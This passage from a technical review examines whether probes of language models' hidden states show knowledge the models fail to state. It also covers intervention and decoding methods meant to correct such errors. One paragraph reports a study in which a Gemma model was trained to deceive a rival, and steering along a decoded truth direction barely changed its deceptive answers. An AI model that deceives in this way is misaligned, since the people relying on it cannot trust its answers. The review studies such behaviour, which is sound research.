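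Some of this drop follows from the network's design, because anything removed in the middle layers will be missing at the end unless a later layer replaces it. The removed direction was also the one the readout uses for the correct token. A trained probe may use a quite different direction, and the same conclusion may not hold for that direction.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) compared the two kinds of direction in Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. It tested 25 facts, with five ways of introducing a falsehood about each. The model was misled most often, on 18 of the 25 facts, when the prompt took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else. When the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model accepted the falsehood for only one to four facts.

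The researchers then selected 25 cases in which the model had repeated the falsehood but a lens still ranked the true answer highly in the later layers. The lens was a variant of the logit lens that takes into account how later layers transform the hidden state. It also supplied a direction v for the false token, scaled to length 1, which they removed at each of these layers as the model wrote its answer:

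h′ = h − (v·h) v

This produced the correct answer in 11 of the 25 cases. Removing a random direction, an unrelated token's direction or the true token's direction never produced it. With so few cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 63%.

Davide and Collovà also trained a linear probe on 640 prompts. It distinguished true from false with 77% accuracy at layer 10, but removing the probe's direction did not change the answers. They conclude that information can be decodable without controlling what the model writes.

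The conclusion is reasonable, but this test supports it only weakly. Removing information about truth is unlikely to correct false answers, so a recovery rate of zero is unsurprising. A better test would check whether the removal makes correct answers wrong. The hidden state may also carry the same information in other directions, which the model could still use after this one is removed.

Removing the false token worked far better here than changing the rival's support did in Ruscio and Thompson's experiment, which corrected at most 7.6% of failures. Davide and Collovà intervened more strongly, erasing the falsehood across many layers, while Ruscio and Thompson only moved the rival's support to a typical level at the readout. The errors also differed. In the Minerva cases, the prompt had introduced the falsehood and the true answer still ranked highly, so removing one competitor could be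 enough. On an ordinary PopQA question, the correct answer often has so little support that another wrong token can replace the rival.

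## Whether a successful probe shows that the model knows

A linear probe on Minerva-7B-Instruct distinguished true from false with 77% accuracy, but removing the direction it had found did not change the model's answers. A successful probe therefore does not show that the model uses the information or knows anything. In the Welsh case, saying that the model knows could mean that it has stored the fact about Blaenavon, or that it internally represents its own answer, Caerleon, as wrong.

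*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that models encode whether their own answers are wrong. When a model refuses a question instead of inventing an answer, its late hidden states must encode the refusal, because they produce it. But whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as the answer, so a model does not have to represent correctness.

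A probe that predicts correctness may be detecting something that only correlates with correctness, such as the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the difficulty of the question. The probe may also have learned the facts from its training labels, or it may detect only information already present in the model's output scores.

### Confidence

Models tend to be more confident when they are right, so a probe could do well just by reading confidence from the hidden states. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's signal remains after accounting for confidence. The probe predicted the model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Carmichael used the probability of the model's top token as the measure of confidence.

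The calculation uses a partial correlation. Let s be the probe's score, e the loss and u the model's lack of confidence, and let r be the ordinary correlation between any two of them. Then

partial correlation = (r_se − r_su · r_eu) / √[(1 − r_su²)(1 − r_eu²)]

Suppose the probe's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the loss, and both have a correlation of 0.6 with lack of confidence (invented figures). Controlling for lack of confidence reduces the correlation between the score and the loss to (0.5 − 0.36) / 0.64 = 0.22, less than half its original value.

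Controlling for confidence reduced the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289 in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. Across 14 models, this control removed 60.3% of the signal on average, with a range of 44% to 76%. Carmichael then trained a small network to predict the loss from GPT-2's final hidden state, the one the readout uses. Controlling for this prediction as well removed about half of the remaining signal and left a correlation of 0.140.

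The remainder also varied widely between models. It was 0.313 in Mistral 7B but 0.093 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same number of layers and hidden-state size. In Pythia, a family of models that share their training data and most of their training recipe, three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads ended up at about 0.10, while the others ended up between 0.21 and 0.38. One of the three started at 0.30 and fell during training, even as it got better at predicting text. A probe's success on one model is therefore weak evidence about another.

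The 60.3% figure doesn't apply directly to probes for correct answers, because a high loss on a token of Wikipedia text may only mean that the sentence could have continued in several ways. Carmichael also tried the same probes on three question-answering datasets. The probe and the confidence score each flagged the most suspicious 20% of cases, and in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, the probe alone caught 11% to 13% of the errors. But two unrelated detectors would also flag different cases. On ordinary text, a random detector would have caught 13.0% of GPT-2's errors that confidence missed, against 14.9% for the probe. Carmichael didn't calculate a random baseline for the question-answering tasks.

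Overlap between a probe's results and the model's confidence mainly weakens the claim that the probe has found something the outputs don't show. The overlap alone isn't evidence that the model doesn't know the answer, since people who know an answer are usually confident too, and a network computes its confidence from its hidden states.

Confidence also can't explain a probe's success when the model is more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% as the maker of the Volvo B58, but the probe still ranked both correct answers above it. Tan and colleagues' probes also did much better than token probability on self-consistent errors, where the model is confident almost by definition.

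### Familiarity with the subject

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned about the subject, whether or not the answer is true. They had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 complete 12,293 factual sentences, then sorted the wrong answers by how much they depended on the subject's name. To measure this, they stopped later tokens from attending to the name and recorded how far the output probabilities shifted. They called an error "associated" if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

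A model makes an associated error if, for example, it says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears alongside his name. (The paper's matching example of a correct answer, that he studied in Chicago, is also wrong, because he taught there rather than studied.) It makes an unassociated error if it names Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom it has learned little.

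The researchers tested how well different detectors distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUCs.

| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
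| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The popularity of a subject, measured by visits to its Wikipedia page, does almost as well on unassociated errors as the probes do. A test that mixes the two kinds can therefore make a probe look much better at recognising truth than it is. Only 16% of Llama's errors were associated. If a probe scored 0.93 on the unassociated errors and did no better than chance on the associated ones, its overall AUC would be

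0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.50 = 0.86

Associated errors are also more common on popular subjects, which people are more likely to ask about. They made up 29% of Llama's errors on the most popular subjects and about 1% on the least popular.

Fine-tuning had the same difficulty. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but after training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

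Associated errors overlap with correct answers partly because the sorting rule selects errors that depend on the subject at least as much as a typical correct answer does. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, but found the same similarity when they corrupted hidden states that the rule had not used. Their probes may also understate what the model encodes. The last-token probe reads only the final layer, apparently at the end of the prompt, before the model has written an answer. Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal at the answer itself, mostly in middle and later layers.

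Even so, that probe scored 0.69 and 0.63 on associated errors, where answer probability and popularity did no better than chance. Familiarity seems to explain most but not all of the success on a mixed test. It explains less when a probe ranks several answers to one question, because every candidate then has the same subject. A probe could still favour the candidate most strongly linked to the subject, but in the Volvo case that candidate would presumably have been BMW.

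### Question difficulty and the probe's own training

A hard question is often hard for every model, so a probe might predict a model's errors without using any information specific to that model. *Masked by Consensus* tested this with Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, the researchers trained probes to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. One probe used the model's own hidden states, and the others used the other two models' hidden states for the same question.

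Across the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave little or no advantage. However, any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems, so one model's chances of success are a good guide to another's. The researchers therefore applied the same probes, without retraining them, separately to the questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

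On these questions, a model's own hidden states did help with factual recall. The reported advantage of about 5% is a share of the possible improvement:

share = (AUC of own probe − AUC of other model's probe) / (1 − AUC of other model's probe)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the AUCs differed by 0.034 and the share was 6.8%, so the best probe on another model must have scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. The same calculation for all four models in the extended test, which added Qwen-3-32B, gives AUCs of 0.49 to 0.57 for the models' own probes. These figures are averages over many layers, but even at the best layer the models' own probes reach only about 0.6. Access to a model's own states therefore does improve predictions on these questions, but the predictions remain poor.

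In maths, a model's own states gave no consistent advantage. On GSM1K, a set of school maths problems, the other models' probes did better at the best layer for all three original models, though each comparison used only 142 to 216 problems. The researchers suggest that how hard a maths problem is depends on its structure, whereas recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has stored. The advantage on factual questions appeared from about layers 10 to 15 onwards, which fits that explanation.

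All these probes use hidden states from the end of the question, before the model generates an answer. The results therefore show how well those states predict whether the model will answer correctly, but not whether they favour the right answer over a wrong one.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* controls for difficulty more directly. Its questions fall into three categories, which the models answered correctly 62%, 33% and 20% of the time. If the categories were equal in size, predicting "right" for the easiest category and "wrong" for the other two would be 70% accurate. Predictions from hidden states were only 2.4 percentage points more accurate overall than the best baseline built from features of the prompt, and 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure questions, and both differences are within the noise of the experiment.

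Unrealistic test data can also make a probe look better than it is. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and got nearly identical results. But they objected that many of the false statements were absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A model would rarely write such a sentence, and a probe might reject it for being odd rather than false.

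Servedio and colleagues therefore built harder tests for each model. They filled a sentence template with every alternative value in the data, such as every other atomic number, and measured each sentence's perplexity, which is low when the model assigns the text a high probability. They favoured the more likely alternatives when choosing false statements. They dropped a fact if the true statement was not among the most likely candidates, assuming that the model didn't know it. For a second dataset, they collected the models' own answers to ordinary questions. They conclude that the earlier findings hold only in part, and that probes still have trouble with text the models generate.

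A probe may also learn the answers from its labels. The 1,000-sample study guarded against this by keeping its test subjects and answers out of the training set. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) used language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to estimate economic statistics. A linear model trained on the hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often gave better estimates than the language model's written answer. More importantly, a linear model trained on other statistics could also beat the written answer, without any labels for the statistic in question.

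In that case the probe can't have memorised the answers. It may still have learned general relationships from the other statistics, for instance that regions with high incomes tend to have low unemployment. The information would then come partly from the probe's training and partly from what the model encodes about each region.

### Information already in the output scores

A model's written answer can hide a good deal that its output probabilities reveal. The researchers behind the puzzle about an ant on a grid also asked Qwen3 models to check 1,200 logical conclusions. Half were valid, and the others contained one change that made them invalid. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "yes" every time, so its answers were useless. However, they could also calculate

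margin = logit of "yes" − logit of "no"

The model answers "yes" whenever the margin is above 0. The researchers instead fitted a cut-off on 29 logical structures and tested it on the thirtieth, holding out each structure in turn. The average cut-off was 2.93. If a valid conclusion had a margin of 3.4 and an invalid one 2.5 (invented figures), the model would accept both, but a cut-off of 2.93 would classify both correctly.

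| Qwen3 model | Accuracy of written answers | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | Accuracy with a new cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 81% |
| 4 billion | 93% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 93% |
| 8 billion | 85% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94% |

The smallest model's margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887, so the output scores already contained most of the information. The probe added 0.076 in that model and about 0.01 in the larger ones. Four solved examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the new cut-off, because they moved the margins of valid and invalid conclusions to opposite sides of zero.

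Some of the probe's success also came from detecting implausible sentences rather than checking the logic. A changed sentence often sounds less plausible, so a probe still reached 0.817 with the premises removed. The evidence that the probe checked the logic is stronger where the researchers swapped the roles of two people or things, which left exactly the same words. On those sentences, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

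A new cut-off would not correct the Welsh error, because the model has to choose between towns and gives the wrong one, Caerleon, the higher probability. The yes-no result suggests testing the model by asking about each town separately and comparing the margins.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) found a similar gap between scores and written answers on factual questions. The researchers exposed three models to false statements about a small set of facts, then compared what each model wrote with its scores for the true and false answers, which were length-adjusted probabilities. In 10 of the 17 cases where Llama asserted a false city, the true city had the higher score. The same happened five times with Gemma and once with Qwen. The scores came from ordinary output probabilities, so finding the gap didn't require a probe, though each condition was run only once.

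Weak output baselines can make hidden states look more informative than they are, so a probe that beats one does not by itself show that the model has hidden knowledge. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examined the default version of P(True) in lm-polygraph, a software library for measuring uncertainty, which reads the probability of "True" at a point where the model would write a different token. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, this gave an AUC of 0.185, so reversing the score would have given 0.815. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, a prompt that led the model to choose between two option letters raised the average AUC by 0.129.

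The measured contribution of hidden states also depends on how much of the model's output the baseline includes. On the multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, Li and colleagues first gave their output classifier the text of the option that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had selected. Adding hidden states raised the AUC by 0.060. When the classifier also received the model's full response, the gain fell to 0.039, so about a third of the apparent contribution of the hidden states had been available in the text.

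Armstrong and colleagues reported in *Correctness Is a Direction* that a direction in the hidden states beat token probabilities by up to 32 percentage points on two multiple-choice benchmarks and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. They concluded that models encode more about correctness than they use in their outputs. But the token probabilities of separately scored options are a weak baseline, especially on TruthfulQA, where popular false answers are likely to get high probabilities. A better output score might have narrowed the gap.

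The same experiments show that a signal can be consistent without indicating correctness. Armstrong and colleagues also computed a direction from the difference between a question with its correct answer and the same question with no answer. This direction was far more consistent across examples than the one that separated correct from wrong answers, but it captured only the presence of an answer, right or wrong. For Gemma-2-2B, it chose the right option 28% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while the direction that separated correct from wrong answers did so 67% of the time.

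The strongest evidence that output scores miss some of the information inside the model is still the 1,000-sample study, where the probe ranked answers better than three output scores did in every comparison. The results on yes-no margins and P(True) suggest that a better output score would narrow that gap. If output scores do contain the information, that doesn't count against the model having it, and only means that a probe isn't needed to find it.

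### Decoding compared with intervention

Even a probe that passes all these controls may be detecting information needed to work out the answer rather than the answer itself. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (Dai, Wang and Xie, 2026) studied this in models that process both images and text. Each image showed a grid of cards with costs, weights, colours and lists of compatible items. The model had to select the only set that met several conditions at once.

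The models could read the cards but rarely solved the problem. Gemma-3-27B answered every question about individual cards correctly, yet chose a valid set on only 20% of the eight-card problems. Misreading the cards doesn't explain such failures, because Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered every question about the cards correctly on 362 of the 400 eight-card grids and chose a valid set on 6% of those.

Dai and colleagues then trained probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt. On eight-card problems, the probes predicted whether a given card belonged to the valid set with an average AUC of 0.69 to 0.73. They were worse at predicting whether the model would answer correctly, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.61.

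The researchers do not conclude that the models had found the solution and failed to report it. A card that is compatible with many others is more likely to belong to the valid set, so a probe could beat chance even if the model had not combined the conditions. Separate guesses about the cards also rarely produce a complete solution. If a probe classified each of eight cards with 80% accuracy, and its errors were independent, it would get all eight right only about 17% of the time.

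The researchers tested whether changing the hidden states could correct an answer. They altered one unsuitable card to look attractive, which misled the model but left the valid set unchanged. They then copied the hidden states for the whole prompt from the original problem into the altered one. In 99 four-card problems on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this restored a valid answer 96% of the time at the first layer tested and 88% at layer 24, but only 3% at layer 27. States copied from an unrelated problem had no effect at the first layer.

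At the first layer, copying the states is almost the same as giving the model the original problem again, so success there is unsurprising. The experiment shows how late in the network a correct computation can still replace a faulty one. It doesn't show that the faulty run had already computed the solution, because the copied states came from a run that answered correctly.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a direction can reveal the truth in a model's hidden states but have little effect on its answers. It used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that reward training had taught to deceive a rival. A linear readout could recover the truth perfectly, but adding its direction to the hidden states made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In another version of the model, which deceived because of its instructions, a direction that was worse at reading the truth changed the answers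 much more. The intervention pushed every hidden state the same way regardless of which answer was true, so even a large change might only have been a bias towards one answer.

### What a claim of knowledge would need

Philosophers disagree about what knowing requires, which affects how to read these results. On a traditional account, knowledge is a true belief held on good grounds, so a language model can know something only if it has beliefs. Some philosophers treat a belief as a readiness to speak and act in certain ways. On that view, a model that answers "Caerleon" 29 times out of 30 hardly believes that the answer is Blaenavon, whatever a probe finds. Others treat a belief as an internal state that represents something and guides reasoning. A model could have such a state even if another process usually kept it from determining the answer.

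The ordinary use of "know" doesn't settle the question either. Someone who can't recall a name but picks it out of a list knows it in one sense and not in another. The K measure avoids this dispute by defining knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. That makes knowledge measurable but doesn't settle whether ranking is enough to count as knowing.

To support a strong claim that the model knows the answer, a probe would at least need to score every reasonable wording of the correct answer above every plausible wrong answer. The wrong answers should include those the model produces, since they are the hardest to reject. Scoring the correct answer above a single wrong one is weak evidence, because random scores would do that half the time.

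To control for rival explanations of its ranking, a probe should also outperform a well-designed combination of output scores, a classifier given only the text, and a probe on another model's hidden states. If it was trained with labels, it should also outperform a copy trained on random labels. Each comparison should use right and wrong answers to the same question, so that neither the question's difficulty nor the familiarity of its subject can separate them.

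Only an intervention can show that the model uses the information. Adding support for the right answer gives weak evidence, because the same method could probably make the model give a wrong one. Removing the information gives stronger evidence if it makes correct answers less likely and removing something else of the same size does not. Ruscio and Thompson's removal test comes closest to this standard, but they didn't apply it to the direction of a trained probe. The 1,000-sample study ranks candidates the most thoroughly but doesn't test whether the model uses the information.

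Finally, a model's knowledge of a fact should affect its answers to related questions. A model that knows the answer to the Welsh question should also favour 2000 when asked when Blaenavon became a World Heritage Site, and should reject the claim that Caerleon became one that year. This test matters most to people who see belief as a readiness to respond, whereas those who see it as an internal state care more about causal use. None of these studies applies all four tests to the same facts. For Blaenavon, the published evidence is that a single probe ranked one of two towns above the other.

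## Correcting errors the model has the information to avoid

Ruscio and Thompson could make a model choose the right first token, but only because they knew which token was right. A practical fix has to work without that knowledge, and it should not change correct answers.

Orgad and colleagues recommend choosing the remedy by error type. For questions that a model usually gets right, they suggest adjusting its internal states to make it more confident in the correct answer. For consistent errors, they suggest searching outside documents, using a probe to choose among several sampled answers, or changing the model's weights. Of these methods, they tested only the probe, which they describe as a diagnostic tool rather than a remedy.

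Majority voting is a simpler way to deal with occasional errors. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 80% of the time. A vote over five samples is then right 94% of the time. But if the model gives the right answer only 10% of the time, the vote is right less than 1% of the time, because voting makes the model's more frequent answer even more likely to be chosen.

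| What repeated sampling shows | Suitable remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly right, with occasional errors | Majority vote | Without a reference answer, this looks the same as a consistent error |
| Mostly wrong, but right in some samples | A probe that chooses among the samples | The probe still picks a wrong answer on many questions |
| Wrong in every sample | Outside documents, or reasoning before answering | No way of choosing among the samples can help |

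Other researchers have tried to change the answer while the model is producing it.

### Inference-time intervention

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make models more truthful by pushing their activations in a fixed direction. They applied this push to attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer.

1. They ran LLaMA-7B on 5,918 pairs of a question and an answer from TruthfulQA, some true and some false, and recorded the output of every head at the last token.
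2. They trained a linear probe on each head. Many did no better than chance, but the best was 83.3% accurate.
3. They selected the heads with the most accurate probes and found a direction θ for each, such as the line from the average false answer to the average true one.
4. As the model wrote each token, they shifted the output a of every selected head:

a′ = a + α σ θ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and α sets the strength of the push.

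The method needs labelled answers to find the directions, but it doesn't need the answer to the question being asked. The push is the same for every question, so it carries no information about Blaenavon. It can help only by making the model rely more on what it already encodes or be more cautious.

Li and colleagues' method raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Caution could explain part of this gain, because TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful. Li and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness, and their main measure also requires answers to be informative. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method raised LLaMA-7B's score on that measure from 26.9% to 43.5%. The model's accuracy on the multiple-choice version rose only from 25.6% to 25.9%, so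 the method seems to have changed what the model wrote more than how it ranked given answers.

Li and colleagues also report that probes of LLaMA-7B's internal states are 40 percentage points more accurate than its written answers, which they cite as evidence that the model encodes correct answers it doesn't give. The comparison favors the probes, which only have to classify answers as true or false. Guessing gets 50% on that task and much less on an open question.

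Later tests were less favourable. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) points out that using the same strength for every answer can spoil those that were already correct. Its own method adjusts the strength for each answer and scored far higher on TruthfulQA. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) describes the original method's gains on LLaMA2-7B-Chat as modest. With the intervention, the model scored 57.6% for truthfulness but only 27.8% for informativeness, as judged by GPT-5.1.

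The effect of steering also depends on the direction used. Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA. Most of their 14 directions for particular kinds of truth made the model more truthful, while their single general direction made it less truthful. However, they compared each correct answer with a wrong one taken from another question, which is easier to reject than the wrong answer the model is most likely to give.

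### DoLa: contrasting early and late layers

DoLa ("Decoding by Contrasting Layers") needs labelled answers only to choose its settings. Chuang and colleagues started from the idea that factual information enters a model's predictions in its later layers. In their example, the model has to name the capital of Washington State. Seattle is a likely answer at every layer, while the probability of Olympia, the correct answer, rises only in the later layers.

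At each token, DoLa applies the readout to several earlier layers, as the logit lens does, and picks the layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones. It then scores each token by how much its probability has grown:

score = log(final probability / early probability)

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" rises from 0.45 at an earlier layer to 0.50 at the final layer, while that of "Olympia" rises from 0.05 to 0.30 (invented figures). The probability of "Seattle" has grown by a factor of about 1.1 and that of "Olympia" by a factor of 6, so DoLa chooses "Olympia".

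DoLa considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability, to avoid favoring absurd tokens whose probability grows from almost nothing. It therefore cannot correct the most lopsided errors, where the right answer falls below that threshold. If each Welsh town were a single token, Blaenavon would have a probability of about 1/30 and Caerleon 29/30, so DoLa would discard Blaenavon before comparing any layers. On a question with two possible answers, the correct one needs a probability of at least 1/11, or about 9%, to be considered.

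DoLa adds little delay, and its original results on four LLaMA models were good. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 26.9% to 40.8% for LLaMA-7B and from 31.7% to 49.1% for LLaMA-33B. However, LLaMA-33B's share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. That model improved on the combined measure mainly because it refused fewer questions, 8% instead of 38%.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues retested DoLa on ten models in *Steering off Course* (2025). They also found that the original scoring added up values that were not proper log-probabilities, which could favour or penalise long answers. The table gives their corrected results on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, with accuracy first and the share of probability that goes to true answers second.

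| Model | Accuracy, without → with DoLa | Probability on true answers, without → with DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 → 0.26 | 0.37 → 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.49 → 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.48 → 0.48 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.54 → 0.54 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.46 |

Under the original scoring, Llama 1 had scored 0.64 on the second measure. Accuracy rose in only two of the ten models and fell in three, even with the best settings Da Silva and colleagues found for each model. Pythia also got worse on FACTOR, a second benchmark, dropping from 51% to 48%.

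The proposed explanation is that correct and incorrect answers become likely at the same layer. For example, if Seattle and Olympia both become likely only in the late layers, comparing the last layer with an early one can't separate them.

### Steering towards the answer a probe decodes

A probe that decodes a specific answer can supply a different direction for each question. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested this with prompts that contain the answer. Each prompt matched several names with tasks, then gave irrelevant text and a question about which task belonged to one of the names.

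They trained a probe on other prompts to decode the right task from the hidden state h. If the probe and the model agreed, the method did nothing. If they disagreed, it changed the hidden state to

h′ = h + 0.5 ‖h‖ d

where d is a direction of length 1 from the model's answer towards the probe's, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The rest of the network then ran as usual. The researchers repeated this on versions of the Pythia models saved at different stages of training, and also steered towards the true answer and in a random direction.

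| Model and training step | Errors | Repaired: probe's answer | Repaired: true answer | Repaired: random direction | Accuracy on all prompts with the probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, step 8,000 | 298 | 56 | 239 | 12 | 25.5% → 23.8% |
| 1.4B, step 143,000 | 271 | 174 | 241 | 21 | 32.3% → 75.3% |
| 6.9B, step 8,000 | 214 | 35 | 98 | 7 | 20.1% → 19.0% |
| 6.9B, step 143,000 | 182 | 100 | 159 | 15 | 32.1% → 59.7% |

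Late in training, the method more than doubled the smaller model's accuracy without access to the correct answers. Early in training, it corrected 56 errors but lowered overall accuracy. If the counts and percentages come from the same run, as the matching totals suggest, it must have changed about 63 of the 102 originally correct answers to wrong ones. On the same assumption, it did this to about 26 of 86 correct answers even in the fully trained larger model.

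In the smaller model, steering towards the true answer already repaired most errors at step 8,000, so the early failures there probably happened largely because the probe chose wrong targets. In the larger model, steering towards the true answer also became much more effective with training, so the effects of wrong targets and weaker steering can't be separated using the counts.

The correction might not need hidden states. On the errors of the fully trained 1.4-billion-parameter model, a classifier trained on the output scores for the candidate tasks was right 18% of the time and one trained on the final hidden state was right 14% of the time, a difference within the noise. Both figures come from a harder test with new prompt wording.

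### Training the model to give the answer

Ravulapalli and Chadha also ran the task on four public versions of OLMo-2-7B. The original version made 194 errors in 400 prompts. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses, the number of errors fell to 58, and two further stages of training reduced it to 48.

Fine-tuning also raised the probe's accuracy, from 79% to 95%, so the hidden states themselves had become more informative or easier to read. The model may therefore have done more than learn to report what it already encoded. Because the answers were in the prompt, the result is weak evidence about facts stored in the weights, such as the one about Blaenavon.

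More training doesn't always help. In a different OLMo model, 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code reduced accuracy from 59% to 51% on prompts with ten assignments. A probe trained before this stage fell from 86% to 71% accuracy, while probes retrained along the way fell only to 79%. Anyone who relies on a probe therefore has to recheck it, and perhaps retrain it, whenever the model changes.

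### Acting on a probe's warning

Detecting an error could be enough to prevent a wrong answer if the model can then correct the error. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted errors in the earlier steps of arithmetic problems, such as adding 3 and 3 instead of multiplying them, and had models with 3 to 8 billion parameters continue from there. Linear probes detected the planted errors with an AUC above 0.98 in every model, but their AUC for predicting whether an error would make the final answer wrong was close to chance, at 0.47 to 0.53.

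The second result is less certain than the first. The models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even without a planted error, so there were few right answers that an error could make wrong.

The researchers then tried three responses to a warning. The first told the model to recheck its work, and the second had it redo the previous step. The third generated four versions of the next step and kept the one the probe rated least likely to be an error. The table shows totals from the published results for Qwen2.5-3B on 65 problems.

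| Response to the warning | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Redo the previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Choose among four versions of the next step | 4 | 1 |

Redoing the step has the larger net gain, but it makes almost as many right answers wrong as it corrects. Choosing among four versions is safer. On Llama-3.1-8B it corrected four answers and spoiled none, though that is too few changes to show that it is safe in general. It also takes about ten times as much computation.

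After the model redid the faulty step, the probe gave far fewer warnings, but accuracy didn't rise to match. Goel and colleagues take this as a sign that the probe may not be detecting what causes the wrong answer.

In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) had models question their own unfinished solutions to maths problems. At selected steps, the model wrote several questions about its work, and a probe estimated the chance of a correct final answer after each question. If the lowest estimate was 0.6 or less, the model answered the most promising question and rewrote the step.

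In the more selective version, this happened in 539 cases, 277 of which would otherwise have been wrong. Accuracy rose by 19 points where the model's five earlier answers had all been wrong, but fell by 14 points where all five had been right. The overall gain in the 539 cases was only 0.2 points.

Some of both changes would appear if the model simply tried again, because a score of 0% can only rise and a score of 100% can only fall. Still, the intervention could not reliably distinguish confident errors from confident correct answers, and majority voting fails for the same reason. For Qwen3-4B on the maths benchmark MATH-500, the procedure increased average output from 698 to 1,104 tokens, while accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.6%.

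### Reasoning before answering

The evidence that reasoning recovers missed facts is better and includes commercial models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the original text leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered four separate questions about it correctly, including two that asked about the fact in reverse. For example, a model might say where Oasis played their first gig but fail to say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

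GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models when they were tested, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts without reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. Across the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they had missed, but at most 20% of the facts that they did not encode.

The passage may help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. Their categories also don't show some of the harm reasoning might do, because a fact that a model recalls directly but gets wrong after reasoning still counts as directly recalled.

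In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning helps models recall facts that need no working out. In one test, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of factual questions.

| What comes before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
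|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Only reasoning that mentions facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Only reasoning whose facts are all correct | 31.3 | 59.8 |

The meaningless phrase produced most of the gain that ordinary reasoning did. Writing it once helped less than repeating it, so the extra computation itself seems to be useful, but on SimpleQA-Verified, results got worse beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

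The content of the reasoning matters too. Without reasoning, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning still off, it answered correctly when the researchers supplied the facts from its own earlier reasoning, which listed the other kings. They had removed any statement that gave the answer away. Meaningless text of the same length didn't help.

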